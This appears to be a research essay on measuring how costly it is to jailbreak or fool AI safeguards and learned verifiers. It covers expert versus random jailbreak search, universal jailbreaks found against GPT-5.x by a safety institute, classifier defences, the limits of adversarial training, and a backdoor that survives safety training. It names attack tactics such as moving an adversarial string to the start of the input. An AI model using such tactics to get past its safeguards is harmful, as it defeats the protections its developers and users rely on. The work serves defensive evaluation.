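This problem probably matters less for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers read 200 answers from earlier models by the same companies and, after rechecking disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks.

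### How much the searcher matters

Expert guidance raised the share of candidate jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 twelvefold, from about 1 in 16 to 3 in 4. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose 26-fold, from 1 in 56 to almost 1 in 2. One experienced red-teamer chose all 500 expert candidates, spreading them evenly across the main types of attack in the pool. The red-teamer did not tailor them to any one model, and Timm and colleagues suggest that doing so would have produced even more jailbreaks.

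If each candidate cost the same to test, the twelvefold improvement would cut the average cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $58 to about $5. The real saving would be smaller because promising candidates go on to longer tests. The expert's pay could also cancel out the saving. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 35 minutes of work would cost about $58, as much as finding one jailbreak by random search.

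The two searches had similar patterns of success across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. The choice of searcher therefore changed the cost far more than the ranking of the combinations. Because only one expert took part, the experiment can't show how much the results would vary between experts. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

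### Attacks that respond to the target

The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues say these can be especially effective against the most robust models, but were too expensive to run at the scale of their experiment. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

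Tests of OpenAI's models show how much this omission can matter. None of the leaderboard's 1,500 candidate jailbreaks was universal against GPT-5.5. But the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final version.

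OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, an eight-hour day of expert work would cost $1,600, below the leaderboard's lower bound of $14,200 for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute had help that a real attacker would lack. Its testers could see the classifiers' verdicts, the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported before launch. An outsider would therefore probably need longer, although the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. (Whether such repairs produce a lasting rise in attack cost is a question for the next section.)

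OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million. The best jailbreak from this search got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks within hours. An attack that takes a lot of machine time to find may therefore take an expert with inside information only a few hours, so a bound on either machine time or expert time is little help in estimating the other.

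The figures for newer models are mostly success rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every request were equally hard, an attacker would need about 18 attempts per success with Gemini 4 Neon and 71 with GPT-6.2 Astra. But some requests are usually far harder than others, so these averages can't be reliably converted into a cost.

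Companies may start to record how much effort a jailbreak takes to use. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy.

### What the defender pays

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence about the compute that safeguards add. Its first design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers as it writes them. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what content is allowed. It also had people attack the system for thousands of hours.

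In a later version, an "exchange classifier" evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Running it on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a lighter classifier that screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the light classifier uses 1% as much compute as the full one and sends on 1.5% of exchanges. Together they then use 1% + 1.5% = 2.5% of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything, a fortyfold reduction.

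*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a fortyfold reduction in compute for the complete system. Part of the saving came from linear probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

More than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. If every hour of testing has the same chance of success, the reasoning behind the leaderboard's lower bound also applies to hours, and 1,700 hours without a success imply, with 95% confidence, that a universal jailbreak takes at least 570 hours on average.

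That assumption is doubtful, because skill varies and testers learn as they go. If 170 people each worked for ten hours, their combined 1,700 hours would reveal little about an attack that takes one person three weeks to develop. The standard for success was also stricter than the leaderboard's, since a jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions would fail this test but pass the leaderboard's 75% threshold. The 570 hours therefore can't be compared directly with the AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours, which is how long an expert took to succeed.

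OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI says the new cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but can also interfere with legitimate work. Users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

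## Does a rising attack cost show lasting robustness?

A rising attack cost shows that a verifier has become harder to fool with the attacks the tester ran. Whether the improvement lasts depends on what else attackers can try. The provers that attacked Kirchner and colleagues' solution checker needed more training steps in later hardening rounds, and Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward models withstood about three times as many steps as before. But the cost would rise in the same way if the developer had only patched the weaknesses that one kind of attack uses, so such a trend doesn't show that the verifier resists attacks in general.

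### Why a rising cost can be good news

A verifier can be useful without being unbreakable, as Ehghaghi and colleagues argue. If hardening raises the cost of getting a message past a spam filter from 0.2 cents to 2 cents, a spammer who earns one cent per message has a reason to stop. A patch against a single attack can also deter attackers for a while if most of them use the same published tool and few could develop another.

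Hardening a verifier against one attack sometimes also protects it against others. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues found an early example, measured in human working time, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to read a three-sentence story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. An exploit was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier accepted.

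They hardened the classifier in three rounds, with a different attack in each. Contractors first wrote exploits by hand while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then paraphrased those exploits. In the last round, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find an exploit, with 95% intervals in brackets.

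| | Original classifier | After three rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) | 2.2 times |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 2 times |

The time needed with the tool rose after every round, including the first two, in which nobody had used it. Training on handwritten exploits and paraphrases therefore gave some protection against a different attack. Exploits found against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had missed rather than side effects of the training.

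However, all three attacks started from people writing short passages of fiction, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise how contractors write when they are trying to fool it. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the hardened classifiers. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, they produced exploits that described injuries directly.

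The tool also offset much of the gain from hardening. An attacker needed 20 minutes against the original classifier without the tool and 26 minutes against the final classifier with it, so someone who acquired the tool during hardening would have needed only 30% more time at the end than at the start.

### When only one attack gets harder

A rise in the compute needed to attack a verifier can be a misleading sign of lasting robustness. Suppose a verifier is vulnerable to two families of attack. Family A optimises strings of characters, and family B uses persuasive arguments in ordinary language. The developer trains the verifier only on exploits from family A, which does nothing to hinder family B.

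| Hardening round | Cost per exploit, family A | Cost per exploit, family B | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $50 | $10 |
| 2 | $20 | $50 | $20 |
| 3 | $80 | $50 | $50 |
| 4 | $640 | $50 | $50 |

A tester who runs only family A will report a 64-fold gain, but the cheapest attack has become only five times as expensive. The fourth round made family A eight times as expensive but did not raise the cost for an attacker who can use family B. The tester cannot see this from the family A costs, which double, then quadruple, then rise eightfold. Extrapolating that pattern would predict a cost of $10,240 after another round.

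An attacker who doesn't know which family is cheaper can alternate between the two, spending equally on each, and will have an exploit after spending at most $100. With ten families, the same strategy costs at most ten times as much as using the cheapest one. The deterrence argument depends on the last column of the table, which a tester can fill in only by running every family that attackers might use.

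The safety training of Qwen3-4B is a real example. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack by 43%. But the stock disguises took the least compute both before and after the training, so an attacker free to choose would use them and need only 16% more compute than before. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no attacks designed around a particular defence, and they say such attacks would probably have lowered their estimates of robustness.

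### How far protection carries over

Howe and colleagues tested whether adversarial training on one attack protects a classifier against others. In most tests, they trained classifiers against the gradient attack, which optimises a string at the end of the input, and then changed the attack's strength, its method or the string's position.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
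|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, up to 64 steps | Same attack, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Gradient attack | Beam search, a weaker attack | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random strings | Gradient attack | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models; larger models benefited less |
| Gradient attack, string at the end | Gradient attack, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
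| Gradient attack, string at the end | Gradient attack, string at the start | No model size was reliably protected |

The most encouraging result is that a classifier's gain against beam search was roughly proportional to its gain against the gradient attack, and was still growing when training ended. Training on random strings helped much less against the gradient attack. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefited because they could learn a simple rule, such as distrusting any input with an unexpected ending, while larger models were already robust enough that such a rule added little.

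Larger models were more robust when the string moved slightly, but the benefit of size depended on the task. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model's protection carried over to the new position when it classified spam, but not when it judged which of two conversations was more harmless, a much harder task.

No model reliably resisted the attack when the string moved to the start. This result is less certain than the others because it rests on only one repeat of the training per model size, instead of several. Each step of the attack takes much more compute from that position, because the computer has to process the whole text again for every new candidate. With the string at the end, it can store its calculations for the earlier text and reuse them. The attacker therefore needs more compute, but no new search method and hardly any ingenuity.

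The failure also makes it hard to say what counts as a different attack. Attacks that put the string at the start and attacks that put it at the end belong to the same family if classified by search method, yet training on one did not reliably protect against the other. A tester who varied the search method but always put the string at the end would have seen protection carry over between methods and missed this gap.

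In these tests, protection carried over best from a strong attack to a weaker one, and from one position to another nearby. Attackers have good reason to try attacks that are stronger or further from the training data. Nasr and colleagues' stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested.

### How the cost falls in cryptography

RSA, a widely used cipher based on factoring large numbers, shows how far the estimated resources needed for an attack can fall while the cipher stays the same. The best method known for an ordinary computer needs about 2¹¹² operations to break RSA with a 2,048-bit key, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A quantum computer could use a different method, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Researchers often state the resources for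 that attack in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, because their number determines how large a machine the attacker must build.

In 2019, two researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025), by one of the two, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits and less than a week. It made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number required at least n error-corrected qubits, because the calculation seemed to require storing a number of that length. In 2024, another team found a way to do it with little more than half as many.

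The size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured in qubits or qubit-hours. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours come to 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits running for a week come to 168 million. The new figures are upper limits, so the true total may be lower, but they do not establish any saving in qubit-hours. The lower qubit count matters because building a large quantum computer is the main obstacle. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a later proposal that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits but would run for nearly a month on hardware that is harder to build.

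AI models now find such improvements too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack uses a mathematical symmetry that nobody had noticed. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), it recovered the secret key of HAWK-256, a version published as a challenge, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic's research also produced a 200 to 800 times faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack still needs an impractical amount of data, and neither result affects systems in use.

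An attacker can also avoid the hard mathematical problem on which a design depends. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. In each case, the fault was in how the designers had built on the hard problem, which remained unsolved. One scheme was meant to commit its user to a single message, but the user could later claim to have committed to any message. Moving an adversarial string to the start of an email is a similar shortcut, since the attacker avoids the well-defended position.

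Attacks on strong ciphers require so much computation that they can become far more efficient and still be impractical, a margin that learned verifiers lack. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum method, found by one of its models, for attacking two current encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. By contrast, if an exploit for a learned verifier costs $640, a method a hundred times cheaper would reduce that to $6.40.

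### A higher cost or a flatter curve

Hardening can change an attack's cost in two ways. It can raise the level, so that the attacker pays more for every success rate, or it can flatten the curve, so that success grows more slowly with extra effort. (This is a different slope from the one on Howe and colleagues' plot of attack compute against defence compute.) Their formula for a single attack separates the two effects:

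p/(1 − p) = kCᵃ

Here p is the success rate and C is the attacker's compute. Lowering k raises the level, and lowering a flattens the curve. The table applies the formula to invented values, with compute in TFLOPs.

| Success rate | Before hardening (k = 0.01, a = 1) | Higher level (k = 0.001, a = 1) | Flatter curve (k = 0.1, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 111 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
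| 90% | 900 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 99,000 | 980,100 |

With the higher level, the attacker needs ten times as much compute for any target success rate. With the flatter curve, the compute needed for 50% success stays the same, so a tester who measured only that would see no change. But an attacker who needs 99% success now needs 99 times as much compute as before, while one who needs only 10% needs about a ninth as much.

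A flatter curve means that extra compute helps the attacker less, but the slope also depends on the attack, so a flatter curve under one attack is not enough to show general improvement. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues found that the curves for Pythia classifiers without adversarial training generally became flatter with model size under the gradient attack, and steeper under beam search.

Patching specific tricks and improving a verifier generally can raise the compute needed for a first successful attack by the same amount. Suppose an attack picks at random from 100 tricks, of which 10 always work, so each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the developer patches nine of the ten, the chance falls to 1%. It would also fall to 1% if a general improvement left all ten working but made each succeed only one time in ten. In both cases, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average for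 a first success, and the chance of having succeeded after any given number of attempts is the same. After that first success, the attacker can reuse the remaining trick against the patched verifier and succeed every time, whereas a trick that worked once against the generally improved verifier will still fail nine times out of ten.

Patching can also flatten the curve. Suppose family A can eventually fool a verifier on all of 100 test inputs, and the developer trains the verifier to recognise family A's strings on 60 of them. Family A's success rate then levels off at 40%, however much compute the attacker adds. Family B may still work on all 100 inputs, so the plateau may not be a fundamental limit, even though it looks like one.

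### What stronger evidence would look like

Testers can tell general improvement from patching by training new attackers against the verifier after every round. Replaying old exploits shows only whether the verifier has learned to reject those and similar exploits. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier resisted most of the exploits found against earlier versions, yet contractors using the tool needed only 26 minutes to find a new one. Even superhuman Go programs have lost to adversaries newly trained to beat them. Several independent attackers are better than one, since a single training run may fail for reasons unrelated to the verifier, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

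Testers also need attack families that the developer has never used in training. In the example with families A and B, keeping family B out of training and then testing it would reveal that its cost had stayed at $50. The transfer tests suggest that held-out attacks should differ in where they place the adversarial text and what kind of text they use, as well as in how they search. If the developer sees the result and adjusts the training until that family's cost rises, the family no longer counts as held out, and the tester needs another one.

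Canale explains the reasoning behind such audits with a simple model. *Observed* alignment is the share of known failures that the developer has corrected, *audited* alignment also counts failures found by an additional audit, and *true* alignment counts all failures. Suppose a developer has corrected all 90 failures that the usual tests reveal, and 30 others remain hidden. Observed alignment is 100%. If an audit finds half of the hidden failures, audited alignment is 90/105, or 86%, while true alignment is 90/120, or 75%. An audit without false alarms can therefore make a model look safer than it is, but never less safe. Testing a held-out family of attacks has the same limitation, because the tester may have overlooked a family that needs less compute.

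A tester can partly avoid this problem by planting a weakness, so that it is certain to exist, and checking whether hardening removes it. Canale did this with Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training that targeted the trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but safety training that did not use the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes. This is a harsh test, because ordinary safety training may never affect a behaviour that depends on one arbitrary trigger. Still, it shows how easily a developer can fix a known weakness while leaving an unknown one intact.

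The attack budget in the test should be far larger than the one used in hardening. Howe and colleagues only doubled the budget in their transfer test. Suppose hardening has reduced the success rate of a 64-step attack to 2%, and the odds of success grow in proportion to the number of steps. A 128-step attack would then succeed about 4% of the time, which still looks safe, while a 6,400-step attack would succeed 67% of the time. Howe and colleagues warn that resisting today's best attacks does not guarantee safety once attackers can run them for longer.

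Testers should also record the time it takes to develop an attack, which FAR.AI's dollar prices leave out. Counting it can favour the defender. Suppose inventing family B costs $5,000 and each exploit then costs $50. After the fourth hardening round, an exploit from family A costs $640, so an attacker who wants only one would spend less by using family A. Each exploit from family B saves $590, so it takes nine to recover the $5,000. On this accounting, the last two hardening rounds did protect against small-scale attackers. The protection ends when somebody publishes family B, because later attackers don't have to spend the $5,000.

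Evaluators can avoid choosing one success rate in advance by reporting the whole curve of attack success against effort, for every attack and after every round. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests of the rewriting attack, the curves for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version cross. The original was more robust than the safety-trained version when the attacker had little compute, but less robust when the attacker had more. A single number would have made one model look more robust at every level of compute.

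An average over many kinds of request can hide a similar reversal. Safety training made the stock disguises less efficient overall but more efficient for some categories, including cybercrime. Testers therefore need separate curves for the kinds of exploit that matter most. For each kind, they can then find the attack that needs the least compute at each success rate. That attack may differ between someone who needs to succeed one time in ten and someone who needs to succeed almost every time.
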